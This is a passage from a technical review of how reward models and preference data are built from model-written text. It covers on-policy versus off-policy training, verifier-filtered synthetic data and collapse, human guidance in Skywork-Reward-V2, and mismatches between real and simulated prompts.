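where each $u$ is the part of a unit vector at right angles to $\theta^*$, in other words that classifier's error.

With many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so the right-hand side is near zero for most teachers. But language models that share training data may have related errors. For a student with $\alpha_0 = 0.8$ (80% accurate) and teachers with values of 0.6 and 0.5 (70% and 67% accurate), the guarantee fails if the better teacher's component along the student's error exceeds the worse teacher's by 0.075. Circular data could plausibly produce such an overlap.

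Later results are mixed. *Olmo 3* (2025) used delta learning to improve an open model's reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that unchecked pairs from two small models improved an 8B model's mathematics about as much as pairs with checked answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. But scores also rose slightly when they trained on pairs in which the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They infer that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. However, both answers in those pairs came from the same model, and nobody had selected the better reasoning, so part of the gain may be unrelated to which answer was labeled as chosen.

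Curci and colleagues had less success when they trained six other models on answers from Qwen3 4B paired with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. Half got worse, and the rest either stayed level or fell well short of what the original, judged data achieved. Results conflict even within one model family. Geng and colleagues raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0, while the fixed pairs of Curci and colleagues did not help OLMo 2 1B. The teams used different generators, model sizes and benchmarks, so it is unclear which difference matters.

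### Whether a policy learns most from its own answers

If the only thing that mattered was how closely the training data matched the policy's own answers, on-policy data would always give better results. Three teams tested this prediction in 2025 by training policies with DPO on pairs that an existing reward model had labelled. Their off-policy answers also came from language models, so the teams were comparing two sources of model-written text.

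*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared the policy's own answers (on-policy data) with answers from other sources (off-policy data), changing only the source of the answers. Overall, the two performed almost equally, but they suited different tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, on-policy data led by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding. Off-policy data led by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations, where many different answers can be good. These smaller leads could be due to chance, because each category contains only some of the benchmark's 805 prompts. An equal mix of the two sources beat both. Sampling the policy's own answers more randomly did not help, since it made them more varied but worse.

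Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) focused on quality in *InCo-DPO*, taking their off-policy answers from the much stronger Qwen2.5 72B. Training on these answers worked better than training on the policy's own answers for a version of Mistral 7B with little earlier fine-tuning, but worse for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which had already had much more. The team then had the stronger model write just the first two to eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer and the policy write the rest, which worked better than using answers from either model alone. In one example, the policy declined to describe an event when it wrote the whole answer, but gave a detailed account when its answer began "A few years ago".

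Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, varied whether a model trained on its own answers or other models' answers in each of two rounds. Llama 3 8B did better with its own answers in both rounds, while Phi-2, a small model, did better with other models' answers in both. Zephyr 7B needed other models' answers first and its own second. Sun and colleagues propose that a weak policy first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones.

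The researchers also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama 3 8B to separate the effect of variety from that of authorship. These answers were better than the off-policy set but less varied. In the first round, they helped about as little as Zephyr's own answers. After a round of varied data, the Llama answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more of the varied data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers.

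The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

| Policy | Study | Before | Off-policy | On-policy | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Li and Khashabi | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 (equal mix) |
| Tülu 3 8B | Li and Khashabi | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 (equal mix) |
| Llama 3 8B | Wang and colleagues | 22.6 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.6 (stronger model's opening) |
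| Gemma 2 9B | Wang and colleagues | 47.9 | 65.8 | 68.4 | 71.9 (stronger model's opening) |
| Llama 3 8B | Sun and colleagues | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 44.5 (on-policy twice) |
| Zephyr 7B | Sun and colleagues | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 (off-policy, then on-policy) |
| Phi-2 | Sun and colleagues | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 (off-policy twice) |

On-policy data therefore works best once a policy can already write good answers. Before that, its own samples may contain nothing worth choosing.

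The studies provide only indirect evidence about reward models. In DPO, training on a pair has to both teach the policy which answer is better and change what the policy writes, and answers that the policy would never produce may do little to change what it writes. A separate reward model only has to score answers. None of the teams trained reward models on the two kinds of data and compared their accuracy on the policy's answers. That comparison would test the matching argument directly.

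### When collapse is a danger

Lambert associates model collapse mainly with "self-training on unfiltered, repetitive, single-model outputs". As safeguards, he recommends filtering the data, removing duplicates, using several different teacher models, and including human data. He thinks leading developers should use synthetic data at scale with these safeguards in place. He says this became workable with models of GPT-4's class, because earlier ones were too unreliable to write or grade training data.

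Lambert is more cautious about preference labels. He cites work in which the best results came from sending difficult cases to people and the rest to a judge, and he expects people to remain essential for establishing correct answers and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. His safeguards against collapse can also fail, because a filter is often itself a judge or a reward model, and if it shares the generator's bias, it will let biased answers through.

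### Biases that a benchmark can hide

The same problem affects the evidence for this view. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 pairs labelled by a judge with a bias towards bullet points. The judge agrees with people on 800 pairs, but its bias leads it to the opposite choice on the other 200. A reward model that gets 90% of the 800 right and chooses at random on the 200 scores 82%, whether it is measured against the judge's labels or people's choices. If it learns the judge's bias from training labels and matches the judge on 90% of the 200, its benchmark score rises to 90%, while its agreement with people falls to 74%.

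Supporters need to show that their gains are not of this kind. AlpacaEval, the benchmark in all three on-policy studies, uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists a model judge among the sources of labels for RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues provide a partial check by also comparing the Self-Taught Evaluator with human judgements. Its agreement with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, rose by only 1.1 points, from 77.8% to 78.9%, but GPT-4 scored only 79.1%, so there may have been little room to improve. Its accuracy on HelpSteer2's human labels rose by 5.5 points, from 65.5% to 71.0%. Both gains were smaller than its 12.9-point gain on RewardBench.

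## The view that the outcome depends on information from outside the models

A third view of circularity is that model-written data can improve a model or ruin it, depending on whether something outside the loop corrects the data and how accurately. The correction may come from human labels, test results, a program that checks answers, or a model trained on data not used to train the others. This view builds on cases like the Self-Taught Evaluator, which gained less against human judgements than on RewardBench, a difference found only by comparing it with human judgements.

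### What a closed loop can and cannot gain

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, put this view into an inequality. Let $X$ be the task as it really is and $Z_t$ the model's weights after round $t$. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ measures how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the task. If the next training set comes only from the model's own output and chance, then

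$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t).$$

This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that no processing of data can add information about their source. If an outside signal $S$ also shapes the round, the limit rises to

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t).$$

The last term is the information about the task that the signal adds to what is already in the weights. It is zero if the signal only repeats information already in them.

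Li and colleagues describe an example from their unfinished work but give no figures. They had a judge infer the standards an answer should meet, then trained each new version on the previous version's verdicts. Each version accepted fewer of the same answers until the judge rejected nearly all of them, though its individual critiques still looked plausible.

The inequality limits information, which is different from performance. The model in the earlier example could go from 60% to 74% correct in a closed loop by training on its own choices, because its weights already held the knowledge it used to choose. The inequality also ignores whether a judge's labels are correct. A judge that always picks the worse answer provides as much information about quality as one that always picks the better answer, but a policy trained on its labels would get worse. The view therefore also needs to account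 for accuracy.

### One round of filtering

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, provide such an account for linear regression. Their data follow

$$y = x^\top\theta^* + \xi,$$

where $x$ is a list of inputs, $\theta^*$ the true weights and $\xi$ random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The first model estimates the weights from a limited set of real data. It then generates new values of $y$, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model learns only from the accepted values.

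The verifier has a centre $\theta_c$, which is its own version of the weights, and a tolerance $r$. It accepts a point if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$ is the verifier's bias. The model never learns $\theta_c$ or $r$, only which points passed.

Filtering trades variance for bias. The trade is easiest to see in the one-dimensional case on which Yi and colleagues build their proofs, where the model estimates a single average. With $\sigma = 1$, the mean of $n_0$ real data points has an expected squared error of $1/n_0$. The model then generates a very large number of points around that mean, and the verifier keeps those within a fixed interval. The expected squared error of the new mean is approximately

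$$m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1 m_3}{n_0}.$$

Here $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the mean, variance and third central moment of a standard normal distribution cut off at the ends of the interval, measured from the truth. If the interval is centred on the truth, $m_1$ is zero. The part of the error from having few real data shrinks because $m_2$ is always below 1.

A verifier that helps a weak model can harm a better one. Suppose the truth is 1.0 and the verifier accepts values from 0.05 to 2.05, so its centre is off by 0.05. Then $m_1$ is about 0.035 and $m_2$ is about 0.29. One round cuts the squared error from 0.0100 to about 0.0021 for a model that started with 100 real data points, but raises it from 0.0010 to about 0.0013 for a model that started with 1,000.

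### Repeated rounds

Yi and colleagues then prove what happens when the process repeats. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's weights and the verifier's centre after $k$ rounds. One more round gives

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k},$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $p$ is the number of weights and $n_k$ is the number of accepted points per direction in that round. The first term is what remains of the previous distance, which shrinks by at least the same factor every round. The second is sampling noise, which vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The model then converges to $\theta_c$, wherever the truth lies.

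In the one-dimensional case, the average of the accepted points lies between the model's estimate and the verifier's centre, so each round moves the estimate part of the way to that centre. A stricter verifier moves it to the same point faster. Without a verifier, each round reproduces the previous model on average, and nothing corrects its errors.

In a simplified example, the true value is 1.0, the verifier's centre is 1.2, the first estimate is 0.5, and each round halves the gap between the estimate and the verifier's centre.

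| Round | Estimate | Error against the truth | Distance from the verifier's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 1.025 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 1.113 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 1.156 | 0.156 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 1.178 | 0.178 | 0.022 |
| Limit | 1.200 | 0.200 | 0 |

The error falls from 0.5 to 0.025 by the second round and then climbs towards 0.2, so the final model is still better than the first. But a model that started at 1.1, with an error of only 0.1, would get worse from the first round on.

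Yi and colleagues tested the theory on images by training a small generator on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new images, a verifier network estimated how likely each was to be real, and the generator retrained on the top 10% for each digit. Its best Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of difference from real images (lower is better), was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for the same kind of generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the images degraded badly.

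However, the strongest verifier had trained on the 60,000 real images, so the loop used information from far more than 500. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, which stopped early or reversed, as the theory predicts.

The team also ran 15 rounds with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, on news summaries. In each round, a verifier kept the one-eighth of the model's summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while an unfiltered version stayed near its starting score. The verifier used a human summary of every article, so the experiment could not show whether a language model drifts towards a biased verifier.

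Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, relax some of the assumptions about the inputs. They confirm that a strict enough verifier shrinks the initial error by a constant factor each round. But they also find that a verifier can be too strict, even when it has access to the exact truth. If training updates only some of the model's weights, a common way to save computation, a very strict verifier leaves too few examples and the error rises again.

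### When the verifier is a reward model

A reward model can act as the verifier when developers sample answers from a policy, keep those that score well and train the policy on them. The reward model's centre is the kind of answer that its training labels favoured, whether people or a judge supplied them. If the theorem carries over, repeated filtering moves the policy towards that kind of answer, even where the labels are wrong.

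Multiplying the numbers in the table by 250 gives an example about answer length. Users like answers of 250 words, the reward model gives its highest scores to answers of 300, and the policy starts at 125. After two rounds the policy writes about 256 words, and later rounds move it towards 300. The reward model's scores improve in every round, so developers cannot use them to see that they should stop after the second. They need to ask users or measure quality in some other way that does not depend on the reward model.

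A reward model may also have no centre. If its score keeps rising with length, it rejects answers only for being too short. Yi and colleagues prove that, in the one-dimensional case, a verifier that rejects values on only one side lets the estimate drift without limit. This drift resembles overoptimisation and is one reason to use a KL penalty, which their model lacks.

Their theorem assumes a fixed verifier, but developers retrain reward models. New labels from people can move the centre closer to what users want, while labels from the policy or related models can make the centre move with the policy. Li and colleagues argue that such a signal no longer counts as external, because it changes with the model it is supposed to correct.

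### How accurate a verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, work out how many errors a verifier can let through. Suppose a generator labels examples and is wrong with probability $p$. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. The ratio of correct to wrong labels in the filtered data is then $(1-p)\phi$ to $p\psi$, and correct labels are in the majority if

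$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Feng and colleagues prove that a simple classifier with unlimited data has 100% accuracy when $p$ is below this threshold and 0% when $p$ is above it.

Suppose the generator is wrong 60% of the time. If a verifier keeps 90% of the correct labels and 45% of the wrong ones, training succeeds as long as the generator's error rate is below 67%, which it is here. If the verifier keeps 70% of the wrong labels instead, that threshold falls to 56% and training fails. Training can therefore succeed with a mediocre verifier but fail with a somewhat worse one. The change from success to failure is this abrupt only because the theory assumes unlimited data. Yi and colleagues, who model errors as coming from the generator's own estimate rather than from random label noise, find a gradual change.

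Feng and colleagues trained a small model to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. At least one of its 50 most probable answers was accurate to within 1% for 60.4% of matrices, but its most probable answer was that accurate for only 19.2%. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original, while with a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The supporters' claim that judging is easier than writing did not hold here, although the model was ranking answers by probability and had not been trained as a judge.

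In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues tested whether a stronger model makes a better verifier. Llama 2 wrote news summaries, and the researchers kept those to which a chosen model assigned the highest probability. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were about as useful as random ones. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a model that beat the original. The researchers point out that Llama 2 was summarising articles it had not seen in its earlier fine-tuning, which brought in new information. Real prompts can thus add outside information even when a model does all the selecting.

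### Human guidance for 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* applies the idea to preference data. Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of them contain model-written prompts or answers. In the first stage of sorting them, people and models worked together through eight rounds:

1. Annotators verified a set of pairs, which the team called gold data.
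2. The team tested its current reward model on the gold data and searched the unverified pairs for ones similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Several language models judged the pairs that this search found, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. The reward model trained on the new labels.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs, then checked the remaining labels with that model and the best reward model from the first stage. Language models judged some of the disputed pairs. In all, 26 million pairs passed.

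Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labeling over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. The company says fewer than 500,000 pairs were fully verified, less than 2% of the final set. But it also reports a rate of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, which would yield only about 80,000 to 120,000 in nine months, so the true share may be well under 1%.

This small share had a large effect. In an experiment on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds, filtering without human guidance raised the score from 71.0 to 74.2, and filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0. The team then reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added them back. This raised the score to 83.0 with guidance but only to 74.5 without it, which suggests that human guidance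 made the system much better at identifying wrong labels.

Annotators needed help to have this effect. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had model-written notes on what a good answer required, and 3.2 points when they could use search engines and language models as well.

In another comparison by the company, language models alone matched 75% of its gold labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without language-model tools matched 81% and 76%, and the combined system matched 93% and 84%. That comparison favours the combined system, because annotators had used the same kinds of tools to make the gold labels. A separate human check of the second stage is better evidence. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the system kept and 92% of those it reversed. When two older reward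 models did the filtering, the figures were 71% and 60%.

Most of the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and Skywork AI could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on so much data. Stronger judges might narrow the gap. The comparison without human guidance also left out the second stage.

### How much outside information is enough

These results do not imply that a fixed share of the data must come from humans. In the theory of Yi and colleagues, more verdicts from a biased verifier only bring the model closer to the wrong answer, so past a certain point the verifier's accuracy matters more than the number of verdicts. Skywork AI found something similar with an early 16-million-pair version of its dataset. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely improved the reward model, but about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier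 open model, which had 70 billion. The amount of human data needed can also grow, because a model may become more accurate than the verifier that once helped it. Mixing real data into each round also brings in outside information.

A judge can also learn the wrong features from accurate labels. Li and colleagues trained a judge on correct solutions all from Google's Gemini and incorrect ones all from MiMo, a model that writes more tersely. The labels were right, but the judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stalled. Accuracy began to improve again once the team balanced the sources. Li and colleagues describe their framework as mainly qualitative, and it does not predict how many labels a project needs.

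### Annotators who use language models

Human labels add outside information only to the extent that they differ from what the models would have said. Suppose a judge and an annotator each pick the better answer in 80% of pairs, and their errors are unrelated. By the measure that Li and colleagues use, each of the annotator's verdicts adds about 0.18 bits of information about the right choice beyond the judge's verdict. This falls to about 0.06 bits if the annotator secretly copies the judge on a random half of the pairs, and to zero if the annotator copies every verdict. The annotator's accuracy is 80% in all three cases, so checking accuracy would not reveal the copying.

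Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about such copying. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had noticed some written by language models. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of such workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. Nine of the surveyed researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey. These figures all concern written text. The rate for preference labels could differ, and copying would be harder to spot because a choice between two answers has no writing style.

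Skywork AI let its annotators consult language models but prohibited them from relying fully on the models. Using a model to run code or look up a fact brings in outside information, but asking it which answer is better adds little if it is also one of the judges. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all available to the annotators, were also judges. The 3.2-point gain suggests that the tools made the labels more informative overall, but the company did not separate the effect of searching and running code from that of asking for a model's opinion.

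*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure what annotators add beyond a language model's labels. The model labels the same questions as the annotators. The score is how often two annotators agree on the same question, minus how often their answers match across two different questions that the model labeled the same. If both annotators simply copy the model, the two rates are equal and the score is about zero. If they judge for themselves, they should agree more often on the same question.

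In tests on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheating, the method reliably detected annotators who copied a model or guessed on some questions. It is less reliable when annotators blend their own view with the model's, for instance by answering "yes" whenever either they or the model would. Zhang and colleagues think catching this may require checking many labels against known correct answers, which rarely exist for matters of preference.

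## Can a reward model judge prompts and answers unlike those it was trained on?

Human labels can correct a reward model only on the kinds of prompts and answers that people have judged. In use, the model also has to score answers to prompts that were not in its training data, and those answers come from a policy that did not exist when people labelled the data. Unfamiliar answers seem to cause more trouble than unfamiliar prompts.

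In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers separately, using a small reward model that scores summaries. When the source text (the prompt) and the summaries (the answers) were in English, the model's choice matched people's preference 72.3% of the time. Translating only the source text into French, Spanish or German lowered this to 70.3% on average. Translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%, and translating both lowered it to 64.4%. The team also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, and found that even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected.

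A reward model can judge unfamiliar prompts partly because only the gap between two answers' scores matters, so a strange prompt does harm only if it changes which answer scores higher. But if a reward model's judgments hardly change when the prompt is scrambled, it may be judging mostly how good the answer looks on its own. That often works for summaries but fails when the right answer depends on the prompt.

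LeVine and colleagues also found that when they used translation to alter summaries moderately, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so the gaps between its scores were too large for how often it was right. They used one small model, and translation is an imperfect stand-in for the differences between human-written and model-written text.

### What model-written prompts leave out

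Most direct comparisons of real and model-written requests come from search, customer service and chatbot testing, not from preference data. In several of them, the model-written requests are two to three times as long. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), which compared questions for a university's information system, model-written questions averaged 15.7 words and real ones 6.8. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real search queries were shorter, though the common words in both sets were similar, but it compared only 51 real queries with 31 model-written ones.

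Synthetic requests can match real ones in average length and still differ in other ways. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examined 1,000 real queries to a Danish retrieval system, of which only 21.0% were well-formed sentences and 8.8% were a single word. Keyword queries written by GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 6.5 words, close to the real average of 7.0, but only 11% had three words or fewer, compared with 27% of the real queries. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated and real customers wrote about the same number of words per turn, but simulated customers used expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9% for real customers.

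The mix of topics also differs. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, 27.0% of students' real questions were about class schedules, compared with 8.3% of the model-written ones. Another 7.5% of the real questions were about the academic calendar, a category missing from the model-written set. Yet the model-written questions drew on more source documents, 165 compared with 53 for the real ones. Making the two sets equal in size did not remove the difference.

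Testing a reward model on the wrong mix of questions can hide its errors, as in the earlier example of refusals. A reward model that often misjudges answers about class schedules would look more accurate on the model-written questions than on the students' own, because a smaller share of the model-written questions are about schedules.

Simulated users are also easier to deal with than real ones. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), they volunteer all the relevant information at the start, put up with mistakes and never show real frustration. AI agents completed 63.6% of customer-service tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated chatbot users gave much more positive feedback. The simulated users often asked how to do something or wanted information analysed, while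 real users most often wanted facts or a piece of writing. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between simulated and real behaviour.

Model-written prompts therefore tend not to be fragmentary, ambiguous, incomplete or impatient, and these traits affect what counts as a good answer. If someone types "kettle refund", the best reply may ask where they bought the kettle or cover the two most likely cases. If every training prompt names the shop, the date and the fault, no preference pair can show when asking a question is better than answering at once. But none of these studies trained a reward model on the two kinds of prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown.

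Better instructions to the generator help only partly. *AutoSim* tried asking for terse messages, revising the prompt repeatedly and giving examples of real messages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones with an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the model's weights closed the gap. *Lost in Simulation* had somewhat more success with instructions. Telling simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the differences.

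### Prompts built from documents and imagined users

Another approach gives the generator something real to write about. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, start from the idea that a request comes from a person with a motive and some background knowledge. They argue that earlier methods produce a narrow range of requests because they expand a limited set of examples or draw on a limited source, such as Wikipedia.

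To build SynthQuestions, a set of a million requests, researchers first gathered 1.92 million conversations from seven public datasets, removed duplicates and kept the 29,000 opening requests that a language model rated highest on seven criteria. For each request, they searched the web for a related page and had a model describe who might ask this and why. They then reversed the process by giving a small Llama model a new web page and some of these worked examples, from which it generated a user, a motive and a request that this user might make. The million requests are those that remained after filtering.

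Llama 3 8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 when fine-tuned on this data, compared with 9.1% when fine-tuned on GenQA, a synthetic dataset ten times as large. The requests in the smaller dataset were also more varied than those in other synthetic datasets, but Zhu and colleagues did not report whether they were as varied as real requests.

Grounding changes the topics of the requests more than their phrasing. In one of the paper's examples, a page on thyroid samples leads to an imagined medical researcher, whose 51-word question names the technique, the sample type and the weakness of current tests. The filter encourages this style because it scores requests partly on specificity and discards low-scoring ones as likely to be unclear. It would probably also discard a short request like "kettle refund".

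### Real prompts in RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are messages that people sent to chatbots and that had not appeared in public datasets. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The prompts cover factual accuracy, exact instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Twenty language models wrote most of the answers, so the benchmark tests reward models on new prompts much more than on new kinds of writing.

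Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but unfamiliar prompts may not be the main reason. RewardBench 2 also has four answers per prompt instead of two, which makes the good one harder to pick. If a reward model prefers the good answer to any given bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will pick the good answer out of four only 73% of the time.

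The team's own reward models give clearer evidence that training data matter. Starting from Tülu 3 8B, they trained one on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged and another on 80,000 pairs that Skywork AI had selected from existing datasets. The model trained on GPT-4o's judgments scored 74.3% on factual accuracy and 71.3% on staying on topic, while the one trained on Skywork's pairs scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Training on both datasets gave 73.3% and 88.9%, which kept most of each dataset's advantage. In mathematics, the choice of base model could matter more than its size. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B reached 71.6%, compared with 69.9% for one built on Llama 3.1 70B.

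Malik and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. In the first experiment, Tülu 3 8B wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The quality of the selected answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

The second experiment used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy by reinforcement learning. The policy began with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised that average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same kind of preference data. Some higher-scoring reward models did much worse. The largest drop came when the reward model and the policy had different starting points. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better on the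 benchmark than those built on Tülu 3 8B (72.8 against 68.2 with both datasets), but often failed to improve the Tülu policy. Both starting models descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training.

Results also dropped when the reward model was trained only on Skywork's data while the policy was trained on prompts from Tülu's data. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in prompts. But the two datasets also differ in their answers, labels and size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar prompts.

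### Why a good selector can be a poor guide for training

Picking the best of 16 answers limits the damage a reward model can do. An answer can be picked only if it appears among the 16, so selection can make a given kind of answer at most 16 times as common. Suppose the policy writes some bad kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts and the reward model scores it 0.5 too high. Selection would raise its frequency to at most 0.16%. In training, Malik and colleagues mostly used $\beta = 0.05$, at which the ideal policy multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so it would appear 69% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the ideal policy, but it can still lead the policy to answers that would almost never appear among the 16.

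Selection also depends only on the order of the scores, but training depends on their size. Doubling every score changes none of the 16-way choices, but it affects training in the same way as halving $\beta$. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training is affected by the spread of a reward model's scores as well as by the model's accuracy.

Part of the difference has a simpler cause. If policies trained with most decent reward models perform about equally well, the reward models' benchmark scores cannot predict much about that performance.

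None of this explains why sharing a starting point helps. A reward model that starts from the policy's own weights may represent the policy's answers in a way that makes them easier to score, but the experiments did not test this. They covered only one policy and reward models that split text into tokens the same way.

### When the policy outgrows its reward model

A reward model can become mismatched with the policy even if both start from the same model and the reward model trains on that model's answers, because the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data from the early policy may not help. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Training then finds the best approximation for the answers in the data, which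 may be a poor one for other answers.

For example, suppose users prefer longer answers up to 250 words and shorter ones beyond that. A reward model that can only fit a straight line to length must slope either up or down. If 90% of the early policy's answers are under 250 words, the best line slopes upward. Once the policy has learned to write longer answers, the best line for those answers may slope downward. Training on a million more pairs from the early policy would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

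New labels on the new answers would solve this, but they cost money and time. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old pairs and give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the early policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight on a pair is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Suppose the share of long answers in the policy's output has risen from 10% to 60%. A pair of long answers gets a weight of $(0.6/0.1)^2 = 36$, and a pair of short ones gets $(0.4/0.9)^2$, about 0.2. Pairs of long answers, which show that users dislike extra length beyond 250 words, made up 1% of the old data but now carry 36% of the total weight. With enough data, the reward model converges on the best approximation for the current policy's answers.

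Reweighting can give a few pairs too much influence. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, about ten would carry more than a third of the weight, and a few wrong labels among them could reverse the slope. Reweighting also cannot make up for old data that have no pairs of long answers. To limit the influence of heavily weighted pairs, the team raised the weights to the power 0.001 in its main experiments, which turns a weight of 36 into 1.004. Probabilities of whole answers can differ by much larger factors, but even a weight of $e^{100}$ becomes about 1.1.

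The team also changed the KL penalty. After each retraining of the reward model, the penalty measured drift from the latest policy instead of the original one, on the grounds that the reward model was now accurate near the latest policy. (In the earlier example of the stock phrase, the same choice let an overused habit persist.)

The table shows the percentage of answers that beat a reference answer after standard reinforcement learning and after three stages of the corrected method.

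| Policy | Task | Standard | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B | Short chats | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Short chats | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains on chat are small. The largest gain on summaries is partly due to a weak standard run, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same Pythia 2.8B model. Only the first row is an average of several runs.

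Much of the improvement came from the new KL penalty. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting and retraining the reward model therefore accounted for about a third of the gain. Weakening the original penalty alone did not match the full method.

In these comparisons, a reward model from Skywork AI, rather than people, both labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers, so the results measure how well a small reward model can keep matching a larger one's judgments. When GPT-4.1 nano did both jobs, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

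### Human writing

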